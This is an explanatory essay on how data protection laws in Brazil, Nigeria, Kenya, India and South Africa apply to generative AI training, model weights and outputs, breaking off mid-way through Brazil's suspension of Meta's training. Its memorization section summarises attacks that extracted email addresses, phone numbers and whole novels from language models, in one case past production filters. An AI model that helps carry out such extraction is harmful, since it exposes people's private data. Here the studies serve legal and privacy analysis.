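# Governing AI behavior through data protection law in countries without AI statutes

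## Data protection law, AI models and the countries without an AI statute

Data protection law governs what organizations may do with information about people. It began in the 1970s as a response to computerized files on customers, patients and taxpayers, and well over a hundred countries now have a general data protection law. Most of the recent ones borrow their structure from the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union has applied since 2018. Legislators wrote many of these laws before chatbots existed, but the laws cover the use of personal data whatever the technology, so they apply to an AI developer that handles information about people just as they apply to a bank or a hospital.

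An AI statute, unlike a data protection law, regulates AI systems as such, across sectors. The European Union has one, the AI Act of 2024, and so does South Korea. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have a general data protection law but no AI statute. In countries like these, the privacy regulator is often the first public body to confront an AI developer, and it has to use legal tools that legislators designed for databases.

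### How a general data protection law works

Data protection law centers on personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A name or a fingerprint qualifies, and so does a job title plus a town if only one person fits both. The law imposes duties on the processing of personal data, which includes any operation from collection and storage to generation and deletion. Most of these duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how the data is processed. India's act calls this party the "data fiduciary", and South Africa's calls it the "responsible party". One AI system can have several controllers. The developer that chooses what to train a model on is the controller for the training, while a bank that later uses the model to sort loan applications is the controller for the sorting.

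A controller needs a legal ground before it processes personal data. Consent is the best known, but a contract with the person or a duty under another law can also serve. Most countries, though not India, also accept legitimate interest, which does not require consent but obliges the controller to weigh its own interest against the person's rights. Fewer grounds apply to sensitive data, such as health or biometric records.

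A controller with a legal ground for processing data must also follow a set of principles for as long as it holds the data. Under the purpose principle, for example, a lender that collected a borrower's repayment history to judge credit may use it for that purpose but may not sell it to a political campaign. The necessity principle limits the lender to the data it needs to judge credit, which is unlikely to include the borrower's phone contacts. The accuracy principle bars it from recording a repaid debt as unpaid, and the fairness principle bars it from using the data in ways that deceive the borrower or discriminate unjustly. Article 6 of Brazil's Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD) adds a principle of prevention, which requires the controller to take measures to stop processing from causing harm. Prevention is probably the principle that applies most broadly to AI, since it covers what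 a system will do to people as well as what went into it. Most other laws address prevention indirectly, through security duties and impact assessments.

People have the right to ask what data a controller holds about them, to have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, to have the data deleted. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa also give some protection against solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement. To enforce these rights, a regulator takes complaints, demands documents, orders controllers to change or stop what they are doing, and imposes fines. Brazil's regulator has even issued orders about what Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, may generate.

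Most of the large AI developers are in the United States and China, so these laws matter to AI mainly because they generally apply to foreign companies. The LGPD covers any company that offers services to people in Brazil or collects data there. Kenya's and Nigeria's acts cover foreign companies that process the data of people in those countries, and India's covers processing abroad if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. South Africa's act is narrower. It covers a foreign company only if the company uses some means of processing inside the country, so it is debatable whether the act applies to a chatbot that runs entirely on servers elsewhere.

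### Where personal data enter a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or sound in response to an input. It uses a mathematical formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To make a language model, a developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the public web. A training program feeds the model passages from this text and has it predict the next word or word fragment. After each batch, the program adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct continuations more likely. Over trillions of fragments, the weights come to encode grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else. Image models learn a different task, usually restoring a picture from noise, but training adjusts their weights in much the same way.

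At this stage the model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. So the developer trains it further, on sample answers that people or other models wrote and on ratings of the model's own answers. Once training ends, the model runs on its weights alone, without looking anything up in the training data.

A company that offers the model to the public runs it inside other software. This software places standing instructions before each user's message, blocks certain requests or answers, and may connect the model to a search engine or a store of past conversations. What users see as the model's behavior therefore depends on both its weights and this software. The difference matters to a regulator because a company can add a filter or rewrite the standing instructions within days, whereas retraining a large model from scratch takes months and can cost many millions of dollars.

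Personal data can enter at three points:

- **Training.** Text from the web is full of people: news stories, forum posts, CVs, court records, family photographs with captions. Copying it and feeding it to a model is processing in the plainest sense of the word. Users' conversations with a chatbot enter here too, if the company trains on them.
- **Weights.** A model contains no file on anyone, only numbers. Yet models memorize some of what they have seen, and with the right prompt may reproduce a passage or a phone number from the training data. Whether this makes the weights themselves personal data is a contested question, and a good deal depends on it, since a right to deletion can apply to a model only if there are personal data in it to delete.
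- **Outputs.** A model can produce a statement about a named person or a picture of them. The output can be personal data even if it is false, and even if the person appeared nowhere in the training set. A user may simply have uploaded the photograph.

A regulator might have a strong case at one of these points and none at another. For instance, a company could have a valid legal ground for using its training data and still run a chatbot that invents criminal records for real people.

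### Bills that have not become law

**Brazil** is the closest of the five to an AI statute. Its bill, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024 and was sent to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee to give an opinion on it (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). According to Congresso em Foco, he chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, the deputy who drafts the committee's version. The committee held twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). On 9 June 2026 Motta postponed the vote, saying that deputies were still working on the text and that it would move only after talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Ribeiro's report was unfinished that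 day (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). He was still the rapporteur in late August, and Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) still treated the bill as before the Chamber on 5 November.

The bill is in the special committee stage, and neither the committee nor the full Chamber has voted on it. If deputies change the Senate's text, it goes back to the Senate before it can reach the president. The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's standing orders, a bill that came from the Senate survives the changeover but a temporary committee does not, so a delay past that date would probably require a new committee. The Chamber finished voting on a technology bill at the end of 2026, but that bill concerns competition in digital markets, not AI (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta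 concorrência de mercados digitais*).

The bill would set up a national system of AI governance headed by Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD. IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025) notes that the ANPD has meanwhile become a full regulatory agency. In December 2025 the president sent Congress a separate bill on this governance system, probably because, under the constitution, only the president may propose laws that reorganize federal agencies.

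Smaller bills that rely heavily on data protection are also moving through the Chamber. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) describes a consumer bill that the Chamber's science and technology committee approved on 23 June 2026. It would let people demand human review of automated decisions and the removal of their data from training sets. The same committee later approved PL 6706/25, which would write into Brazil's internet law that data protection rules apply to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026). Neither bill is law, and PL 6706/25 seems to add little for personal data because the LGPD already covers any processing of them.

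**Kenya's** Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, had its first reading on 2 April 2026. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a parliamentary tracker, still listed it at the second reading stage in August, with no recorded vote. In October the Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected it. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed because it thought AI legislation should wait for a national policy. The recommendation does not end the bill, but the bill is now unlikely to pass.

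Unlike a data protection law, Kenya's AI bill would impose duties based on what a system might do, whether or not it handled personal data. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes a new AI Commissioner who would sort systems into four classes by their risk to health, safety, rights, the environment or society. Deploying a system in the "unacceptable" class would be an offence. Anyone deploying a high-risk system, in health care or finance for example, would first have to assess its risks and then keep its decisions explainable.

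Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that committee members thought the fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance duties would together drive small local developers out of the market. This argument is stronger for the duties than for the penalties. The bill's maximum penalties were a fine of five million shillings and two years in prison, and Kenya's Data Protection Act already allows an administrative fine of the same size and longer prison terms for some offences. That act remains the main law for AI in Kenya, as the accounting firm EY (2026) observed before the bill failed in committee. iAfrica reported that the High Court issued an order on 6 February 2026 on an urgent petition, which argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens rights to privacy and equality.

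**Nigeria** has several projects but no AI bill as advanced as Brazil's. In June 2026 Vincent Olatunji, who heads the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, announced that the commission would seek a review of the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023, which has not yet been amended. According to Ojuokaiye's *NDPC Eyes Data Law Amendment To Address AI, Privacy Concerns* (2026), he argued that the act mentions emerging technologies only in broad terms and that regulators need clearer guidance on AI, robotics and big data. In early July, THISDAYLIVE's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reported that a wider law on the digital economy and electronic government was weeks away. Two months later, allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026) still described the country's AI rules as yet to be put together, though the government had already launched GovGuide,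 an AI assistant for public services in several Nigerian languages.

In the meantime, the existing act mainly regulates what happens to data, but section 37 also regulates what AI systems do with them by giving people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. Godwin Agaba Ochube therefore overstates the point in allAfrica's *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026) when he argues that the act regulates only what happens to data, so that profiling and biased outcomes mostly fall outside it.

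**India** has chosen not to pass an AI law for now. The IT ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025, say that existing laws can handle most of the risks and that a separate AI law is not yet necessary. Because the guidelines are voluntary, India relies more on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, most of which is not yet in force.

Argentina follows the same pattern as these five countries. It has had a data protection law since 2000, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) lists several AI bills under review in both chambers of the country's Congress, including one on the use of AI by providers of goods and services.

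### Five data protection laws compared

The entries below follow the text of each law. "Grounds" means legal grounds for processing.

| Law | Regulator | Main provisions relevant to AI | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: LGPD (Law 13,709 of 2018) | Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD) | Art. 6 principles; arts. 7 and 11 grounds; art. 18 rights; art. 20 review of automated decisions; art. 38 impact report | 2% of revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infraction | September 2020; sanctions from August 2021 |
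| Nigeria: Data Protection Act 2023, with the General Application and Implementation Directive 2025 | Nigeria Data Protection Commission | S. 24 principles; s. 25 grounds; s. 28 impact assessment; s. 34 rights; s. 37 automated decisions; the directive's provisions on emerging technologies | For controllers "of major importance", ₦10 million or 2% of the previous year's gross revenue, whichever is greater | June 2023; directive from September 2025 |
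| Kenya: Data Protection Act 2019 | Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | S. 25 principles; s. 30 grounds; s. 31 impact assessment; s. 35 automated decisions; s. 40 correction and deletion | Administrative fine of 5 million shillings or, for a business, 1% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower | November 2019 |
| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, with the Rules of 2025 | Data Protection Board of India | Ss. 4–7 grounds and consent; s. 8 accuracy and security; s. 10 and rule 13 assessments and audits; s. 12 correction and deletion | ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), for failing to take reasonable security safeguards | In phases, November 2025 to May 2027 |
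| South Africa: Protection of Personal Information Act 2013 (POPIA) | Information Regulator | S. 11 grounds; s. 16 accuracy; s. 24 correction and deletion; s. 71 automated decisions | Administrative fine of R10 million | July 2020; compliance due by July 2021 |

Small differences of wording in the penalty column have large effects. Nigeria's act uses the greater of two amounts, so the fine grows with the company and has no fixed ceiling. Kenya's uses the lower, so no company can face an administrative fine above five million shillings, or about 40,000 US dollars. A fine that small will not persuade a major AI developer to retrain a model, but the power to order the company to stop processing data could, because it threatens the service itself.

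India is bringing its data protection act and rules into force in three steps. The definitions and the provisions that set up the Data Protection Board took effect on 13 November 2025. Rule 4 followed on 13 November 2026 (Verma, 2026, *DPDP Dilemma*). It lets companies apply to the Board to become consent managers, intermediaries through which people can give, review and withdraw consent in one place. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) reported that the government had not yet finalized any appointments to the Board. The provisions that matter for AI come in the third step, on 13 May 2027, when the duties of data fiduciaries, the rights of individuals and the penalties begin (Rijo, 2026, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*).

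The government has kept adjusting the text in the meantime, including through a 2026 order that clarified the duty to audit data and the consent rules for children and people with disabilities (India Briefing, *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*, 2026). Until May 2027, Indians must rely mostly on 2011 rules under the Information Technology Act, which mainly cover sensitive data such as passwords and health records. Someone in India who finds that a chatbot has their home address cannot yet use the 2023 act to make the developer delete it.

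## When a model's training data, weights and outputs count as personal data

Once India's act is fully in force, that person will still have to show that the address is personal data wherever they want it deleted. The address is plainly personal data in the chatbot's answer, but it is much harder to say whether it is also personal data inside the model.

Information is personal data if it relates to a living person and someone could identify that person. The fullest recent account of both conditions is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Brazilian and Kenyan laws define personal data in much the same way, so the draft is a good guide to the arguments that regulators there will hear, although it isn't binding in either country.

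Information can relate to a person through its content, as a medical record does, or through its purpose or effect. A car's service record is about the car, but it also relates to the mechanic when a garage owner uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. A person can be identified even without a name if they can be told apart from others, and so treated differently, by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Whether information is personal data can also depend on who holds it. A coded patient file may be personal data for the hospital that has the key but anonymous for a research institute that has no way to get it.

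### Training data

Text from the web usually meets this test easily. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, list news outlets, social media, forums and blogs among the usual sources and treat many of them as likely to contain personal data. A single forum post may include a username, a town, an employer and a complaint about someone else. A photograph of a recognizable face relates to a person by its content, even without a caption, and face search engines now let strangers identify the people in many such photographs.

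Removing names and phone numbers does not always make text anonymous, since a job title and a town can be enough to identify someone. The EDPB also treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying any person in it is insignificant. A few pages missed by the filters are therefore enough to bring a collection of billions under the law. A developer could avoid the law's requirements only by training on material that never concerned people, such as weather readings or protein structures.

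In most countries, data protection law covers personal data used for training even if it came from public web pages, though India's act exempts data that people have made public themselves. The law therefore applies to the training of practically every general-purpose model. But at this stage it governs how data is collected and used, not how the finished model will behave.

### Weights: the Hamburg view

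The best-known argument that a model contains no personal data comes from Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI. The premises of HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) are roughly these:

1. A language model does not hold text. Software first cuts text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, and turns each one into a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments carries any information about her.
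2. What the model learns is how tokens relate to one another, for instance that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does. These relations describe general patterns of language. The details of individual people disappear in the process, and nobody can fully reconstruct the training data from the result.
3. In the cases that the EU's Court of Justice has decided, personal data pointed to a particular person, as an IP address, an exam answer or a vehicle number does. Tokens and the relations between them do not point to anyone.
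4. Models do sometimes reproduce training data, but a match may be a coincidence. Deliberate extraction takes disproportionate effort or may even be illegal, and the Court disregards means of identification that are unlawful or disproportionate.

If this argument is correct, storing a language model would not count as processing personal data. People could request access, correction or deletion only for the chatbot's inputs and outputs. A company that deploys a model would not break the law just because the developer trained it unlawfully. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

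### Weights: the EDPB view

Five months later, the EDPB (2024) reached a different conclusion in Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's regulator had requested. The board accepted that a model usually contains no records that anyone could look up. But information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read, and personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (its weights). The EDPB therefore considers what someone could get out of the model.

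On this view, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the personal data of anyone in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, intentionally or not. A regulator has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It may therefore judge a public model, which unknown people may attack in unknown ways, differently from one that only a company's employees can access. Some models are clearly not anonymous, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

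I think the HmbBfDI's first three premises concern the form in which a model holds information, while the EDPB thinks form does not matter. The EDPB has the stronger argument here. A single letter carries no information about Mia Müller either, but letters arranged in a text file can contain her medical history. The HmbBfDI replies that a file can be restored exactly, even from an encrypted copy, whereas no key turns weights back into the training data. That is true of the training data as a whole, but it does not protect a person whose phone number the model reproduces.

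### What memorization experiments show

Experiments can test the fourth premise, about effort and coincidence. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that took no special skill or access. The researchers gave GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, a blank email header 5,000 times and let it continue. They then compared the addresses in its replies with those in the Enron emails, internal messages from a bankrupt American energy company that were part of the model's training data. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct addresses from those emails, or about one for every thirteen prompts.

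The comparison with the training data was necessary because a model that has to write an address will nearly always produce something that looks like one. Even a match could be a lucky guess, since a model that has learned a company's address format might produce a real address from a common name. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), which discusses books, argues that a claim of memorization needs a negative control, meaning the same test on text that the model cannot have seen.

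*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) includes such a control. The researchers gave extra training on Enron emails to LLaDA-8B, a model that fills gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. They then measured what share of the email addresses and phone numbers it could restore, both in messages from the extra training and in messages that had been no part of it. With the masking pattern that worked best for addresses, the results were:

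| | Messages used in the extra training | Messages not used |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 6.33% | 0.11% |
| Phone numbers | 4.56% | 0.05% |

Guessing explains very little of this. Hamburg's second premise fails for at least some people, because an exact phone number is not a general pattern of language. The GPT-J attack is also evidence against the fourth premise, because typing a blank email header takes little effort and is not obviously illegal.

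The experiments have limits. GPT-J dates from 2021 and has none of the filters that companies now put around their chatbots. LLaDA-8B was given the surrounding text, which an outsider would rarely have, and still restored fewer than one in ten addresses. But filters do not always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes getting two entire novels, nearly word for word, out of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study covered only fourteen books, however, and a famous novel appears on the web far more often than a person's phone number.

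Whether a model's weights contain personal data about someone seems to depend heavily on how often that person appears online. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 language models for facts about 200 people by checking whether each model rated the true fact as more probable than false alternatives. Memorization rose with model size and with the person's presence on the web. The same weights could therefore contain personal data about a senator but nothing recoverable about her neighbor.

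On effort, the HmbBfDI also argues that only someone with the training data can confirm that an extracted detail is real. This is a fair point about outsiders, but the developer has the training data, and even an outsider can check a phone number by calling it. A ban on extraction would not settle the question either, because the EDPB now presumes that people obey the law but lets evidence rebut the presumption, such as evidence that nobody enforces the ban or that people have broken it in similar situations.

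On this evidence the EDPB's approach is more convincing, but it is hard to apply. Developers have to show that extraction is unlikely, and Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. For example, a test that gives a false alarm for 0.1% of records will wrongly flag about one in a set of 1,000, so a few real leaks would not stand out. Such a test can suggest that a model leaks little on average, but the legal standard protects each individual.

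The EDPB's 2026 draft offers a cleaner comparison, at least in principle, between a model trained with a person's data and the same model trained without it. If both versions infer that a man in Recife probably speaks Portuguese, the inference rests on information about the population. If only the first version produces his phone number, that output relies on his data. Because retraining a large model is expensive, developers will mostly have to argue from weaker evidence.

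### Where regulators outside Europe stand

Neither European position binds regulators in Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, India or South Africa, and *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that existing data protection frameworks don't directly address information held in a model's parameters. Brazil's ANPD had an opportunity to take a side in its January 2026 technical note on Grok. In a separate inquiry into Grok's training, the company behind the social network X had told the ANPD that it took measures against memorization (ANPD, 2026). The ANPD mentioned this in the note but took no position on whether the weights contain personal data.

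The text of Brazil's law probably supports the EDPB's position. Article 12 of the LGPD treats anonymized data as personal again if someone could reverse the anonymization with reasonable efforts, so the answer depends on how likely and how costly reversal is. India will probably settle the question late, because its Data Protection Board still had no members six months after the government set it up.

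The choice affects small companies as well as large developers. A startup in Nairobi might download an open-weight model and keep it on its own server. If Kenya's regulator followed Hamburg, storing the file would raise no data protection issue. If it followed the EDPB, the startup might be holding personal data about thousands of strangers and would need a legal ground for doing so. The original developer could no longer withdraw the startup's copy or put it behind a filter.

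### Outputs

There is much less disagreement about outputs. Hamburg and the EDPB both accept that a chatbot's answer can contain personal data, whatever the weights contain. The ANPD's enforcement staff applied the same idea to synthetic images. They reasoned that synthetic content is personal data whenever it refers, directly or indirectly, to an identified or identifiable person, so generating it is processing. If the generation involves biometric data, they considered the result sensitive data, which can be processed on fewer legal grounds under the LGPD.

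A fake picture of someone can probably be personal data even though what it shows never happened. Data protection laws give people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and that right would be pointless if false information could not be personal data. The LGPD also supports the ANPD's position, since its definition of processing expressly includes producing data. The first two steps therefore look sound, although they come from a staff note and a court could disagree.

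The third step is more doubtful. In *The Grok case in Brazil*, Moraes asks whether synthetic images are now biometric data. The note does not fully settle this, because it states only that the result is sensitive *when* biometric data are involved. In *Deepfakes*, Alkmin, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) go further, writing that manipulating faces and voices directly involves sensitive data. The ANPD published their study, but it is expressly not an official position.

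These images can be argued to be biometric data because an image editor has to process the shape of a face closely enough to keep the person recognizable, although its purpose is not to establish who anyone is. The GDPR counts data as biometric only if they result from specific technical processing and allow or confirm a person's unique identification, so an ordinary photograph does not usually qualify. The LGPD lists biometric data as sensitive without defining them, which leaves the ANPD more freedom to interpret the term. If the ANPD interpreted it to cover every recognizable synthetic face, developers could no longer rely on legitimate interest for harmless edits such as changing the background of a family photograph. Under a narrower interpretation, sexualized images would still be open to challenge because people did not post their photographs for that purpose.

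### Four hard examples

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a named accountant in Lagos has been convicted of fraud. The statement is about her, and her name and profession identify her, so it is personal data even though it is false. The HmbBfDI considers a similar case and concludes that the person can demand access to the chatbot's input and output, their correction and, where the conditions are met, their deletion. On the EDPB's view, she might also have a claim about the weights, but only if they contain something that came from her data. If the training data contained nothing about her, the weights may contain nothing about her to correct. The company would still have to deal with the output, probably with a filter.

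When a user uploads a photograph of a real woman and asks for a sexualized version, data protection law applies whether or not the model's weights count as personal data. The model may have learned nothing about her, but the photograph is personal data, and so is the altered image as long as someone can recognize her. The law applies even if she has no account with the company. The ANPD's staff also rejected the idea that only the user is responsible, because the harmful result depends on processing that the company built into its own service. The law would not apply, however, to an equally explicit image of a person who does not exist.

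It is harder to decide whether inferences about anonymous users are personal data. A user might never give her name but mention night shifts, a hospital and folic acid, from which a chatbot infers that she is a nurse and pregnant. The content of the inference relates to her, so whether it is personal data depends on whether anyone can identify her. If she has an account, the company can link the inference to it and treat her differently, for instance by showing her advertisements for prams. The EDPB regards even a pseudonym derived from someone's browser settings as enough to identify them in this way. Brazil's law may be somewhat narrower, because article 12 of the LGPD mentions behavioral profiles as personal data only "if" the person is identified. If the model runs on her phone and sends nothing to anyone, there may be no company that processes her data.

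Finally, suppose a chatbot explains how to make a toxic gas from household products. The explanation is not about anyone. It could affect people, but the EDPB counts an effect only if processing the information could lead to a particular individual being treated differently from others, and the recipe does not single anyone out. Brazil's principle of prevention does not apply either, because it covers only harm from the processing of personal data. If the user asks how to poison a named neighbor, the law applies to what the conversation reveals about the neighbor, but not to the same recipe without the name. The record of who asked is also personal data, so a regulator could order the company to store it securely or delete it, but the chatbot could still give the recipe to anyone else who asked.

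## Consent and the other legal grounds for training a model

A private company that trains a model on social media posts or web pages can realistically rely only on consent or legitimate interest as its legal ground. A contract can be the ground for processing data to run a chatbot for a paying user, but most people whose words are in a training set have never had a contract with the developer.

### What valid consent requires

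Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and India define consent in similar terms. People must agree freely, for a specific purpose, and with knowledge of what they are agreeing to. The company must be able to prove that they agreed, and they can withdraw their consent later. India's act also requires a clear affirmative action, so a pre-ticked box is not enough. Brazil's LGPD makes generic authorizations void.

These conditions are practical for a small dataset collected for one purpose. For example, a company that pays five hundred Yoruba speakers to record sentences for a speech model can explain the project to each of them, keep signed forms and remove the recordings of anyone who drops out before training begins.

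A developer that copies billions of web pages cannot get consent from everyone whose data they contain, because it has no way to reach most of them. Someone who wrote a forum post in 2009 may have used a nickname and an email address that no longer works. The post may also be about her brother, who would have to consent too.

Social networks can at least ask their own users for consent. Facebook has 102 million active users in Brazil, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, and Meta could in principle ask each of them. But their consent would not be free if they would lose their accounts by refusing. In *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos*, Pires (2026) reports that a Brazilian court considered a similar condition in a case about press content. It issued an injunction suspending a standard-form clause that let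 people keep their accounts on Meta's networks only if they authorized data collection. Payment can also undermine consent, as Brazil's regulator and Kenya's High Court both found when the Worldcoin project offered people cryptocurrency for scans of their irises.

Specific consent is also difficult because a company that names "training generative AI" as its purpose still cannot tell a user what a general-purpose model will later do. If she withdraws her consent after training, the company can leave her posts out of the next training set, but the existing weights keep whatever the model learned from them.

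### How legitimate interest is weighed

*O caso ANPD v. Meta* (Lima and Augustini) breaks the Brazilian test for legitimate interest into three conditions: the company has a legitimate interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the rights and freedoms of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

A company in São Paulo that wants to train a Portuguese chatbot on public posts easily meets the first condition, since selling a chatbot is a lawful aim. The second is harder to reconcile with the necessity principle, because developers want as much text as they can get. In a summary of its public consultation on AI, ANPD (2026) listed this conflict as the first of fifteen questions. The company can resolve part of the conflict by treating the text and the personal details in it separately. It may need a hundred million sentences of everyday Portuguese, but it does not need the phone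 numbers in them, and software can remove most of those before training.

Most disputes are about the third condition. The company has to consider how private the data is, what people expected when they shared it, how they could be harmed and what it will do to prevent that harm. It can improve its case by letting people opt out, replacing names with codes or testing the model for memorization. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models takes the same approach and lists output filters as a possible safeguard.

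A regulator has more reason to ask how a model will behave when a company relies on legitimate interest than when it relies on consent, because the company needs the chatbot's filter as part of its argument for training. Valid consent to training doesn't depend on whether the chatbot has a filter, although the law's other principles still apply.

Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya word the legitimate-interest test differently. Brazil's law requires the company to respect people's legitimate expectations. Nigeria's act is stricter on this point. Under section 25, an interest is not legitimate if people would not reasonably have expected the processing. Under Kenya's act, the test is whether the processing is unwarranted given the harm to the person, which gives the regulator more discretion. However, section 37 of the act bars commercial use of personal data without express consent or authorization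 in a written law, and the 2021 regulations define commercial use broadly, as use that advances commercial or economic interests.

If section 37 covers training, a company in Kenya could hardly ever rely on legitimate interest to train a commercial model. The wording of the regulations favors a complainant, though a developer could reasonably reply that the regulations mainly concern advertising and sales, and that such a broad reading would make legitimate interest nearly useless to any business.

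### One public post under four laws

Suppose a woman wrote a public post under her own name in 2019. She complained that her landlord, whom she named, had raised the rent, and added that she couldn't move because her diabetes clinic was nearby. A foreign company that sells a chatbot in her country now copies the post to train its next model. The post contains three kinds of information, and the laws treat them differently:

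| | Her complaint | The landlord's name | Her diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Legitimate interest is possible | Legitimate interest is possible | Legitimate interest is not available |
| Nigeria | Legitimate interest, if she could reasonably have expected training | Same test, applied to him | Legitimate interest is not available |
| Kenya | Legitimate interest, unless section 37 requires express consent | Same | Allowed because she made it public, subject to section 37 |
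| India, from May 2027 | The act does not apply | Consent, unless an exemption applies | The act does not apply |

In Brazil, article 7 of the LGPD waives the consent requirement for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but it preserves their other rights and the law's principles. The company still has to justify the new use. In their note on Grok, the ANPD's enforcement staff found that the sexualized images the chatbot made from people's photographs were incompatible with the original sharing of those photographs. Training a chatbot on a complaint about rent departs much less from the purpose of the post, so that reasoning does not settle her case. The waiver also does not cover the information about diabetes, because it applies to the ordinary grounds in article 7 and not to the shorter list for sensitive data in article 11.

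Under Nigeria's act, how much protection a post has depends greatly on when it was posted. Older posts have more protection because hardly anyone who posted in 2019 expected a company to train a chatbot on their posts, while someone who posts today, after years of news about it, may well expect it. Nigeria has not yet tested this argument against a developer. Its cases against Meta concerned matters such as advertising and transfers of data abroad.

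India's law gives the least protection to the woman and the most to her landlord. Section 3(c)(ii) excludes personal data that the person it describes has made public, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. The act gives the example of a person who shares her data on social media while blogging her views. The woman's data is therefore outside the whole act, so she cannot use it to make the company disclose, correct or delete its copy of the post. The landlord did not publish his name, so the company would need his consent or one of the "legitimate uses" in section 7, a closed list of purposes such as medical emergencies, employment and certain functions of the state. None of them fits training a commercial chatbot.

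A scraper cannot sort posts this way accurately. Software can recognize a name, but it often can't determine whether the person with that name wrote the sentence, or whether the author has since deleted it. Section 3 does not clearly address deleted posts. A developer could argue that the exclusion applies because the woman once made the data public, and she could answer that "publicly available" means available now. The exclusion also covers only what she published. If the chatbot later states that she was evicted for not paying, the act could apply to that claim because she did not make it public.

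### India's research exemption

A developer in India could also rely on section 17(2)(b), which exempts processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics. The exemption applies only if nobody uses the data to make a decision specific to the person it describes, and if the processing follows the standards set in the government's rules.

The act does not reserve the exemption for universities, so a company's research laboratory can plausibly rely on it for an experimental model. A commercial chatbot is a harder case because it is trained to be a product that customers will use on real people. Developers do call their training work research, and adjusting a model's weights involves no decision about the landlord. But if a letting agency asks the chatbot whether the landlord is trustworthy and acts on the answer, the first condition may not be met, at least if the answer draws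 on the post.

The exemption therefore seems safest for models used only for research, and a company that moves one into a product would need a different legal ground for the data it has already used. Brazil and Kenya also make allowances for research, but Brazil limits its research ground to research bodies, which the law defines as public or nonprofit organizations.

### Brazil suspends Meta's training

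The fullest test of legitimate interest in these countries began on 22 May 2024, when Meta changed its privacy policy worldwide. According to Lima and Augustini, Meta would train its generative AI on what people published on Facebook and Instagram, including photographs, videos and captions, but not on private messages. The new policy took effect in Brazil on 26 June.

Meta had notified its European users by email and in its apps. After complaints to European regulators, including Ireland's, it suspended the plan in Europe on 14 June. Brazilians received no such notice. On the day the policy took effect, the consumer institute Idec (2024) complained to the ANPD, citing Meta's treatment of Europeans.

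The ANPD responded within a week. On 2 July it issued a preventive measure, an urgent order made before a case is decided, telling Meta to stop using personal data to train generative AI. According to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024), the order covered all of Meta's products and the data of people who did not use them, and it set a fine of R$50,000 for each day of noncompliance. That was about 9,000 US dollars, which Meta earned roughly every two seconds in 2024, so the fine alone is unlikely to have persuaded the company to comply.

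The board adopted the reasoning of one of its directors, Miriam Wimmer, whose vote relied on four main points.

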